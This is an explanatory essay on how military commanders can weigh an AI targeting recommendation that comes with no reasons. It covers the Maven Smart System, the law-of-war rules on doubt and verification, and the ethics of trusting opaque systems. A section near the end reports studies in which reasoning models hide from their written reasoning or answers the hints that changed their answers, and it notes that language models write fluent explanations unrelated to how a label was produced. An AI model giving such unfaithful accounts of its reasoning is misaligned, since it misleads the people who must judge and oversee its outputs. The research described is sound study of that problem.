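# Strike, delay, seek more information or decline: how military officers can weigh an AI recommendation

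## The decision and the system that advises on it

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a commander assessments or recommended actions, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and planning, and now also for targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how. An officer who receives a recommendation to attack can strike now, delay, seek more information or decline. The choice is harder when the system gives no reasons for its recommendation, because the officer must then judge both the target and the software with little information about either.

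### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computer decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Such systems follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. A machine-learning model relies on statistical patterns extracted from a large body of data, so there is no comparable calculation to redo. People often find it hard to follow how such a model gets from input to output, which is one reason an officer may receive a recommendation without an explanation.

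Nadibaidze and colleagues sort current systems by function. Some collect, organise and present data, some use past patterns to estimate what is likely, and some prescribe a course of action. Many do more than one of these, and targeting systems tend to combine them. A targeting system gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications, and an image-recognition model marks vehicles, buildings or people in them. Other models infer what cameras cannot show, such as a person's seniority in an armed group from that person's contacts. The system then ranks the possible targets and may propose a weapon for each. An early mistake can affect every later step. If a model has taken a workshop's deliveries for military supplies, the ranking and the choice of weapon will be based on that error and will look just as definite as they would without it.

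Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both may make the same mistake, but a wrong nomination is closer to a killing, and nomination software also lets people offload the decision about who lives or dies. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a similar reason. They use it because it is the common term, but they don't assume that the software always helps the person who receives its output.

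Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its users decide in advance what kind of object it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever its sensors detect. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to attack each particular target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the effects of the same error in both. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard the output, and a score alone gives the user very little to challenge.

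The line between advising on a decision and making it can blur, because the same equipment may do either depending on how its crew has set it. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. US policy nevertheless depends a good deal on the distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute the gap to a presumption that such software preserves human judgment. They think the presumption is wrong because the software narrows the choice before the officer sees it.

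The targeting cycle, the sequence of steps through which a force finds, attacks and reviews its targets, helps show where the narrowing happens. Doctrines number the steps differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. Commanders first set the overall objectives. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and match weapons to them. In the third phase forces carry out the mission, and in the fourth they assess what the attack achieved. The phases overlap, and later ones often lead back to earlier ones. Autonomous weapons belong only to the third phase. Decision-support software can be used in any phase, though Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting objectives as more of an aspiration so far. It has reportedly been used to nominate and prioritise targets and to track them once chosen, and it can also help assess the damage afterwards. So an officer who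 approves a strike in the third phase may be relying on an inference from the second that now looks like a settled fact because the target is on the list.

### The Maven Smart System

The main US example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Defense Department founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. Much of the public information about the system's functions appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

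The system puts many sources of intelligence on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and mark each potential target with a yellow box. When a user selects a box, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. More recently, the system has incorporated large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which analysts can question in ordinary language. A former technology chief of Maven said these models help interpret an enemy's intent, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop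 courses of action.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the reporter Katrina Manson, who spent time with Maven's developers in 2023 and 2024. By the developers' count, people had been present at six points in the loop that can lead to a lethal strike. Software was replacing them at three of those points, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to hit. Manson noted that US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean something closer to supervision than the human "in the loop" that military leaders often promise.

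The public figures on speed show large gains, but they come from people who favour the system. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the wartime cell had used more than 2,000. That result may not hold in war. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. Part of the saving comes from reducing drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project's daily work, recalled that analysts once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing them. A smaller cell also has fewer people who could catch a mistaken label before a strike, although a large share of the 2,000 were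 presumably moving data around rather than questioning them.

None of these figures measures how often the targets were the right ones. CSIS suggests that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it gives is about speed. Nadibaidze and colleagues report a claim by a director of the US agency that manages much of Maven's image analysis that its models equal or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That may well be true for a tank in the open, but a person or a model has to infer what is inside a building. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early experiments with the technology in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when AI entered US targeting there, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. A rise over the same period does not establish that the software was the cause,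 but it does count against assuming that faster targeting is also more careful.

More officers are using the Maven Smart System. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) cites a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and who linked the growth to the war with Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which means it is formally approved and has its own place in the budget.

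### An invented case and its four options

In an invented example of the decision an officer faces, a decision-support system advises a brigadier to strike a building in the daytime. The system lists the building as a rocket store. The screen gives no reasons, only a confidence score of 90%, which is the system's own estimate of how likely it is that the building is a rocket store. If the system is wrong, the building is a civilian workshop, full of people by day and nearly empty at night. A drone could look at the building again in 40 minutes, but the enemy may move the rockets before then.

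The score applies only to the identification, not to whether a strike would be lawful or worthwhile, and the screen doesn't show how often answers scored at 90% have been right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical staff that is under much the same time pressure as the brigadier but has more information. Its ranked target list gives sources and an estimate of civilian harm next to each confidence level. When the target prepares to move, an analyst asks the system for options that use only the forces already in place. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

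Three rules of the law of armed conflict limit the choice. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Precautions in attack require a commander to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the brigadier's case, distinction depends on what the building is, precautions on whether a second look by the drone is feasible, and proportionality on who is likely to be inside. How much doubt the law tolerates is a separate question.

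Striking now means authorising the attack based on the information already available. Delaying means holding the attack back until a later time or event, in this case nightfall. Looking further means seeking particular information before deciding, in this case by sending the drone. Declining means rejecting the recommendation, so that the building is no longer considered for attack unless someone makes a fresh case for it. The options can follow one another, so the brigadier might send the drone and then wait for dark if its pictures are inconclusive.

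People easily confuse delaying with seeking more information, because both take time. Delay lets circumstances change. By midnight the workshop, if it is a workshop, will be nearly empty, and a mistaken strike would probably kill far fewer people. But the brigadier will know no more about the building than at noon, and the score will still be 90%, unless news arrives by luck, which is a poor basis for a plan. Seeking more information changes what the brigadier knows. The drone may film men carrying long crates under guard, or mechanics eating lunch in the yard, and either sight ought to shift the brigadier's estimate. It doesn't make a strike less dangerous for the people inside, since the workshop will be just as full 40 minutes later. Both options give the enemy time to move the rockets, but waiting until night gives them much more time than the drone's flight.

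A further look cannot remove every doubt either. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to explain what it calls irreducible uncertainty. Enough tosses will establish that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but they don't help predict the next toss. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A camera may help the brigadier find out what the building holds now, but whether the enemy will move the rockets in the next 40 minutes depends on a decision the enemy may not have made yet.

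Declining to strike has consequences, just as striking does, even though it can seem safe because it avoids the deaths a strike could cause. If the system is right, declining leaves the rockets in the enemy's hands and endangers the people they are aimed at, rather than those a strike would harm. Leaving the recommendation unanswered is also a decision, in effect a delay with no set end that nobody has chosen.

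The software may not show the officer all four options. In the public demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, the user picks a target and then compares ways of striking it by time, distance and fuel. A brigadier using a screen like that would have to think of delaying, seeking more information or declining without being prompted.

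## What the law of war requires when the target is in doubt

The law of war limits attacks but never requires a commander to attack, so it always leaves the brigadier free to decline, delay or seek more information. It can forbid striking now, and in the invented case it very probably does, because the building may be civilian, the only ground for attacking it is a score without reasons, and a drone could check it in 40 minutes. Unless that wait would cause a serious military disadvantage, the brigadier has to check first, however well an immediate strike compares with the other three options.

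### The treaty and the states it binds

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, counted 177 parties to the protocol in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the academy's Articles of War blog. The United Kingdom and Norway are parties, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not.

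States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, which binds every state because states generally observe its rules and regard them as law. According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer on the 2026 Iran war, the Protocol's core provisions on targeting generally reflect custom. The duty to verify a target is one of the more clearly customary provisions. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers it likely to be customary in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The presumption that applies in cases of doubt is less firmly established. Nasu and Watts call its customary status unsettled, and they note that the Red Cross's study of customary law leaves the presumption out of its formal list of rules, though the commentary is favorable to it. A British and an American brigadier therefore have much the same duty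 to send the drone, but their lawyers might disagree about what to do if its pictures leave the target in doubt.

### How doubt affects the status of a building

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Storing rockets in a workshop would make it a military objective through its use. Those circumstances can change after a building is entered in a database. As the *Expert Q&A* explains, a site that armed forces used in the past becomes civilian again once they have stopped using it and nothing suggests they will return. If the brigadier's system labelled the building months ago, the label may no longer be correct.

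Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The article gives a place of worship, a house and a school as examples. Nasu and Watts point out that the rule is narrower than people often assume. It applies only to doubts about use, and it does not cover objects such as transport and communications installations, which often serve both soldiers and civilians. A workshop where civilians repair things for other civilians is not among the article's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and the workshop fits the description well enough.

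Article 50(1) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. The drafters changed "presumed" to "considered", partly because several delegations wanted a text that soldiers would find easier to understand. Nasu and Watts read the change as a sign that the drafters wanted to discourage soldiers from shooting before checking who someone is, without bringing courtroom rules about burdens of proof to the battlefield. In the brigadier's case, people in or near the building count as civilians if nobody knows who they are.

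Both rules apply only when there is doubt, and states disagree about how much is needed. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it limited the presumption to cases of "substantial doubt". Soldiers under fire from a house have little doubt about its use. The brigadier has no such direct evidence, and the system's score implies a one-in-ten chance that the building is something else. That chance is hard to dismiss as insubstantial when a mistake would mean striking a room full of mechanics, and the true error rate could be higher.

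### Verifying the target, reducing harm and calling off the attack

Article 57 sets out what an attacker must do about these doubts. Throughout an operation, the attacker has a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, such as a smaller bomb, and the method, such as attacking at night, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, although a warning to this building would also prompt the enemy to move the rockets.

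Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could expose a civilian to attack. Someone decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, someone chooses the method and the features for recognising them, and a person or a machine applies those features to a particular case. The force may then have to locate the target before attacking it. If the law demanded care only at the beginning, later carelessness could undo that care. Wolf imagines a force that studies a factory thoroughly, concludes that it is a lawful target, and then orders its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. In the brigadier's case, nobody disputes that a rocket store is a lawful target, so the risk lies in how the system classified this building as one.

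The duty continues after the brigadier approves a strike. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the aircraft is already on its way when the drone's camera shows workers carrying engine parts into the yard, whoever can stop the attack must do so. An approval is therefore harder to justify legally if the force cannot withdraw it.

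The reference to excessive harm comes from the rule of proportionality, which is in both Articles 51 and 57. Under this rule, an officer weighs incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects against a military advantage that must be concrete and direct. The rule doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies, and it doesn't help determine what the building is. The brigadier would be wrong to treat harm to the workers as incidental to an attack on a probable rocket store, because if the building is only a workshop, there is no military objective for the harm to be incidental to. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of a US missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, raises a related problem. If poor verification leads an officer to believe that a building is an empty military facility, the officer will expect few civilian deaths, and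 the strike will look proportionate.

Nor can waiting until night settle the brigadier's legal difficulty. An empty workshop is still a civilian object and still an unlawful target.

### The US manual since 2023

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives its personnel authoritative guidance on these rules, and its position on doubt has changed completely. From 2015 the manual stated that under customary law "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Its drafters thought a presumption would require more certainty than is possible in war, and feared it would encourage enemies to hide among civilians, knowing that American forces would hesitate. The manual did forbid attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* argued that the denial of a customary presumption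 rested on fundamental legal errors.

On 31 July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position. Under the revised section 5.4.3.2, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual calls this presumption the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment, and according to a footnote, it should not be read as a set of complex rules of evidence. When it announced the change, the department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

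Critics disagreed about whether the new text is too demanding or too unclear. Nasu and Watts think it goes beyond the Protocol, because the treaty's rule applies only in case of doubt, while the manual's presumption seems to apply from the outset. They ask whether troops will hesitate when they shouldn't. *The Civilian Presumption's Durability*, a more sympathetic post in the same Articles of War series, finds in the new wording an implied burden of persuasion on whoever decides to attack. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, regards the change in legal interpretation as significant but finds the text confusing to implement. Under the new text, the brigadier has to start by presuming that the building is protected, and somebody has to produce information that it isn't.

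The 2023 wording still appears to be current in late 2026. *When Intelligence Fails* cited the section as current in March. Just Security's list of articles on the *Law of War Manual* includes at least one piece from August 2026 or later, and none of the dozen newest titles announces a new edition. This evidence is indirect, but lawyers argued so much over the last revision that they would probably have commented on another.

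An American brigadier may have the same manual as in 2023 but less help in applying it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Secretary Hegseth of systematically weakening legal protections. It reports that he removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

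### How sure an attacker must be

None of these texts states the required certainty as a percentage. The standard in a manual on air and missile warfare, which a group of experts drew up at Harvard, is "reasonable grounds to believe" that a normally civilian object has become and remains a military objective. The standard in the US manual is information that "indicates" as much. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, also from the Articles of War series, describes the difficulty for military lawyers. Some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so the lawyer must tell the commander to presume that a person is a civilian but cannot say what would overcome the presumption.

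The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss would let the required certainty vary with the stakes. The more important the target and the fewer people a mistake would harm, the weaker the evidence a commander could act on. Norway's military manual takes a similar approach, weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A variable standard is attractive mainly because any fixed threshold gives bad results in some cases. A 95% threshold would forbid an attack on a launcher that is 90% likely to be real and about to fire on a town, yet 96% certainty about a minor storehouse in a crowded street would satisfy it.

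The worry about a variable standard is that military value can make up for weak evidence, at the expense of people who have done nothing to lose their protection. The attacker also estimates that value, and attackers usually consider their own targets important. Defenders of the approach can answer that the standard can also rise. A building full of people raises the certainty required, so the brigadier would need better evidence at noon than at midnight.

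Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, argues for a stricter standard. The moral argument is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. If the brigadier holds fire and the enemy later launches the rockets, the enemy has killed the victims, but if the brigadier bombs a workshop, the brigadier has killed the workers. On this view, the importance of the rockets is a reason to find out more about the building, but it does not justify bombing it on poor evidence. The legal argument is that a presumption of civilian status protects people very little if an attacker can set it aside whenever the target would be valuable enough.

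A strict standard also has victims, even if the enemy does the killing. Wolf gives an invented example in which software flags only people who match every feature of a profile. Of those it flags, 99 in 100 are real targets, but it misses half of the real targets because they don't match completely. Accepting partial matches would catch more targets but also flag more civilians. The fighters missed under the strict standard may go on to kill people as blameless as the workers in the building. The old US objection also applies here, because a force known to require near-certainty gives its enemy a reason to store rockets in workshops.

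I can see where the views differ without being certain which is right, and in the brigadier's case they differ only a little.

The rockets are in storage, nobody has reported an imminent launch, and the building is full by day, so even the variable standard requires strong evidence. The two views would lead to different answers if a launch seemed ten minutes away and no drone could arrive in time. Schmitt and Schauss's approach might then allow a strike at 90%, while a strict standard might still forbid it. An expected-value calculation can put a number on the variable standard, but no treaty does so. Both views require the brigadier to make any feasible check first, so they differ only on how to treat the doubt that remains.

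### The reasonable commander and the unexplained score

Lawyers judge a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information reasonably available at the time. The standard allows for honest mistakes because it excludes what people learned only after the strike. As *When Intelligence Fails* describes the US approach, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the obligation, but a sincere belief formed negligently does not make the strike lawful.

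"Reasonably available" information includes more than what the commander already has. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal. In the committee's view, a commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them properly. The drone hasn't taken its pictures yet, but the brigadier can get them by asking.

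A machine's output can count as information too. Commanders have long relied on informants and analysts whose reasoning they could not fully inspect, and the treaty does not exclude evidence because software produced it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special mandate under the Geneva Conventions, accepts that such systems can help commanders comply with the law. But it insists in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a human must determine whether an object is a military objective. That person should weigh the output alongside all other information reasonably available, and someone who attacks on the output alone is acting as a "human rubber stamp".

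The ICRC also recommends that developers let users see how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight the system gives to its data, how current those data are, and the limits of the system's testing. Because these are recommendations, a screen that omits this information is not unlawful for that reason alone. But a reasonable commander would want to know all of it, and the brigadier's screen provides none of it.

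Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the assumption that AI decision-support systems are harmless because a person approves the result. They examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

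Dorsey (2025) extends the concern to proportionality in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warning that commanders may come to treat a legal and ethical judgment as a computation. One of her examples, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, predates current AI. Some forces use this figure for expected civilian deaths to help determine who may approve a strike. It can help to organise decisions, but an expected toll below the cutoff may still be excessive if the target has little military value. Commanders could make a similar error with a confidence score if they come to treat 90% as a pass mark.

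A fair reply to both works is that human analysts also mislabel buildings. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a machine must produce more false positives, meaning civilians or civilian objects wrongly classified as targets. The score is therefore not legally objectionable just because a machine produced it. Wolf's first precaution is to establish how often the system produces false positives. Without that figure, which the brigadier doesn't have, nobody can judge whether using the system is acceptable or what a further check would gain.

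Wolf also distinguishes the features that make something a lawful target from proxies that tend to accompany them. Rockets inside the building would make it a target, while lorries arriving at night would only be a proxy, since a busy workshop might receive them too. An officer who reviews the data the system used and asks whether the result looks right is likely to miss an error in the data themselves. A better check uses features the system did not have. The drone may provide these, so flying it is more useful than spending another 40 minutes looking at the screen. A reasonable commander could send the drone because of the unexplained score, but would have difficulty defending a strike based on the score alone while the drone was available.

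### When a second look is possible but slow

The states that drafted the Protocol understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Military considerations can therefore limit the duty to verify, but they cannot override the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects. Wolf concludes that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, which may include delay, the use of scarce equipment, danger to the force's own troops and a smaller chance of hitting the target.

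The benefit of a check depends on how often the system errs. Wolf considers a check that would halve the errors of two systems. If two in ten nominations are wrong, the check prevents one wrong nomination in every ten. If one in a hundred is wrong, it prevents one in every two hundred, and a harmful delay becomes harder to justify. If the brigadier's score is taken at face value, one nomination in ten is wrong, which is half the first system's error rate and ten times the second's. Each error is also worse by day, when people are inside the building.

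But checking would take 40 minutes of a drone's time, and the rockets might be moved before it finished. That risk matters militarily, but the brigadier needs some reason to think it is large. Reports of lorries backing up to the doors would be a reason. The fact that enemies move things would not be enough, because it applies to every target and would abolish the duty to verify targets. The drone might also be the only one protecting a patrol under fire, and diverting it could get soldiers killed. *When Intelligence Fails* accepts that feasibility depends on the time and resources available, but argues that the feasibility standard requires at least reasonably current data, particularly for a fixed site that the attacker can observe. The building is a fixed site, and the drone can evidently reach it.

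Time pressure is harder to assess when the force itself created it. A headquarters may have promised its superiors a certain number of strikes by evening, or bought software that proposes targets faster than its staff can check them. The Protocol has no express rule on this, but its wording counts against lack of time as an excuse. Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and the duty of constant care applies during planning. A force that arranged its work so that nobody had time to verify targets would have failed in that duty before any target appeared.

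Speed is a legitimate military concern, but it does not by itself settle whether to check a target further. It can protect a force's own soldiers, and no force has enough analysts and drones to check everything at leisure. Wolf also counts it as a military disadvantage when the same staff can process fewer targets, though a force can often reduce that disadvantage by slowing its own schedule. Pressure from the enemy is different, since the brigadier cannot postpone an enemy rocket launch. A superior's deadline falls somewhere between the two. The brigadier may have had no part in setting it, so the failure may lie mainly with the headquarters, but the brigadier can still ask for 40 minutes more.

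If the drone then films guarded crates of rockets and no sign of civilian work, a strike satisfies the rule of distinction, and the brigadier can turn to proportionality and the choice of weapon. If it films an ordinary workshop, the brigadier must drop the attack. It may also film both rockets and mechanics at work, because armed groups do store weapons where civilians work. The rockets would make the building a military objective, and the mechanics would count as civilians in the proportionality assessment. If the rockets seem likely to stay until dark, Article 57 requires the brigadier to wait for the mechanics to go home, because waiting is a feasible way to reduce the harm.

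## Whether an officer may rely on a recommendation without reasons

An officer may reasonably rely on advice that nobody can explain if the adviser has a good record in similar cases. The brigadier has no such record for the system that labelled the building a rocket store, and official guidance offers little help. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, finds no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand the systems they use, and little disclosure of how those systems work. The brigadier's options depend on why the reasons are missing.

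### Four ways an explanation can be missing

Sometimes nobody can understand a model's workings, a problem that Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) call opacity in *Justifiability and AI*. A neural network uses millions of numerical weights to label a picture. Its engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why it identified a particular roof as that of a rocket store. Asking the staff for reasons doesn't help in such cases, because they don't know them either.

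In other cases the reasons exist but the screen doesn't show them. The software may store the images, dates and intercepted calls that support a label but display only the score, perhaps because a designer wanted an uncluttered screen or a contractor wanted to protect a product. It is worth asking for the reasons, because an analyst with the right access might be able to open the file in a minute.

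Secrecy can also hide the sources. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy adds to the opacity of the system and makes outside checks harder. If the label came from an informant who lives near the building, showing the report to the whole headquarters could get the informant killed. The brigadier may have no right to see the report, but someone with clearance can read it and answer narrower questions, such as whether there is more than one source, when the source last saw the building, and whether it was this building or the one next door.

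Finally, the system may give reasons that did not produce its answer. A language model will write a fluent explanation of almost any recommendation if asked. This is the hardest problem to notice, because the officer already has what looks like an explanation and no obvious reason to ask for another.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. In a common test, they add a misleading hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

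In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young cites an earlier study that found lower rates, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

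A model's working and its answer are separate texts, and a user may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 55.4% of them, the working mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. None of 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it.

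Counting keywords is a crude way to measure this. A model may mention the professor without having relied on the professor's view, or may paraphrase the hint in words the count misses. The tests also used exam questions, which are very different from targeting decisions.

Two other papers help show when a model's stated reasoning deserves more weight. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the effect of written reasoning on the answer to the difficulty of the task, and describes reasoning models as more faithful than others but "far from perfect".

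An image model can label a building without producing any text. If a language model then writes an explanation for the brigadier, the label did not depend on that explanation, so there is little reason to expect it to reflect how the label was produced. The explanation might cite guards at the gate and lorries at night when the label came from a two-year-old database entry. The brigadier would then look for lorries instead of checking the entry's date.

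### Trusting a system as one trusts a specialist

None of this rules out relying on the system as a commander relies on a human specialist. A sonar operator may be sure that a faint noise is a submarine but unable to explain how it differs from other faint noises. A captain who has often seen that operator proved right will still act on the report. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz (2024) as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions, and the comparison with a specialist is one natural way to argue for that view. The philosopher Ross also compares opaque AI with human experts, in a debate over whether people demand more transparency from software than from one another.

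Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair a system. Its users need to predict how it will behave, which they learn by training with it. Wood draws an analogy with animals in combat roles. The handler of a mine-detection dog does not know what the dog smells, but knows how it behaves when it is tired or when someone has spilled fuel nearby. The handler does not have to foresee everything the dog will do on a given morning, only how it responds to the things it may meet. Wood also worries that explanations could do harm if they lead a force to think that anyone can operate the system without that training.

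The comparison favours the specialist in some respects, though. The captain can ask whether the operator has heard a noise like this before, and "no" is a useful answer. An image model may give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the claim that people and AI are equally opaque. People tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give, whereas a program's explanation need not constrain its next output. An analyst who says they flagged the building because of its guards will usually reconsider on learning that the guards are shop staff.

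The brigadier also has no equivalent of the captain's long experience with this operator at this task, which makes the captain's trust reasonable. Wood's argument requires users to have much the same kind of experience. A brigadier who has trained with the system for months and learned when its labels go wrong could justify relying on it much more than one who first saw it last week.

### What follows from Move 37

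In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a series against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. Fan Hui, a professional who was judging the match, later said that humans never play this move because it is bad, and added that "we don't know why". AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it once in 10,000 times. Commentators later treated it as the move that won the game, and AlphaGo won the series 4–1.

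The episode counts against always preferring the human expert. Fan Hui's objection was also an expert judgement given without reasons, and it was wrong even though it drew on centuries of play.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to show it. AlphaGo had practised against itself on a scale no person could match, and it maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one, whereas people often play for the larger win. Simpson imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. The system's data might show that few enemy infantry are nearby and that a tank could dislodge the enemy before it finishes preparing its positions,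 but the commander may see none of this. Such advice may offer the greatest advantage, which a commander will miss by rejecting every recommendation that seems strange.

Because the advice contradicts the usual principles, the commander cannot use those principles to assess it. Simpson thinks the commander can then rely only on the system's general reliability, but that can mislead. Suppose that 90 of a system's last 100 recommendations were right. The staff would have agreed with 88 of the 100, and 84 of those were right. The other 12 surprised them, and only 6 of those were right. The system was right 90% of the time overall but only half the time when it surprised the staff. A commander who receives a surprising recommendation should therefore ask how often the system's surprising recommendations have been right.

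Simpson also argues that commanders can have a duty to follow a recommendation they don't understand. A patient may refuse an unexplained treatment and accept a worse outcome, because the patient bears the risk, but a commander who prefers an intelligible plan to a better one imposes the extra risk on soldiers, who are bound to follow orders. Simpson says the duty applies only if the force knows that the recommendation will serve the campaign's objectives better. That is hard to know, because someone who doesn't understand a move can't tell whether it is brilliant or a blunder. In Go, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner. A later version of AlphaGo played itself 4.9 million times under those conditions, and no headquarters can test the advice it receives in anything like that way.

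The analogy is even weaker in the brigadier's case. Move 37 was an action, and an action can succeed because nobody expects it. The system's label is a claim about what is inside a building, and it is no more likely to be correct because it is hard to understand. If it puzzles experienced analysts, that is a reason to check the data. The risk also falls on different people. The soldiers in Simpson's argument accepted some danger when they joined up, but the workers in a workshop did not. Simpson holds that autonomous weapons must not make a force's own troops safer by endangering people who are not liable to attack, and the same limit ought to apply to advice about whom to bomb.

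### When a track record applies

A record supports trust only if the present case resembles the cases in it. Simpson accepts that commanders will have trained with a system before using it in war, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because training cannot reproduce the real enemy, who adapts. The observations in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written to accompany a report by Arthur Holland Michel, make the similar point that deception can quickly make training data obsolete. If the enemy learns that night deliveries attract strikes, it can arrange night deliveries to a workshop and move its rockets by day.

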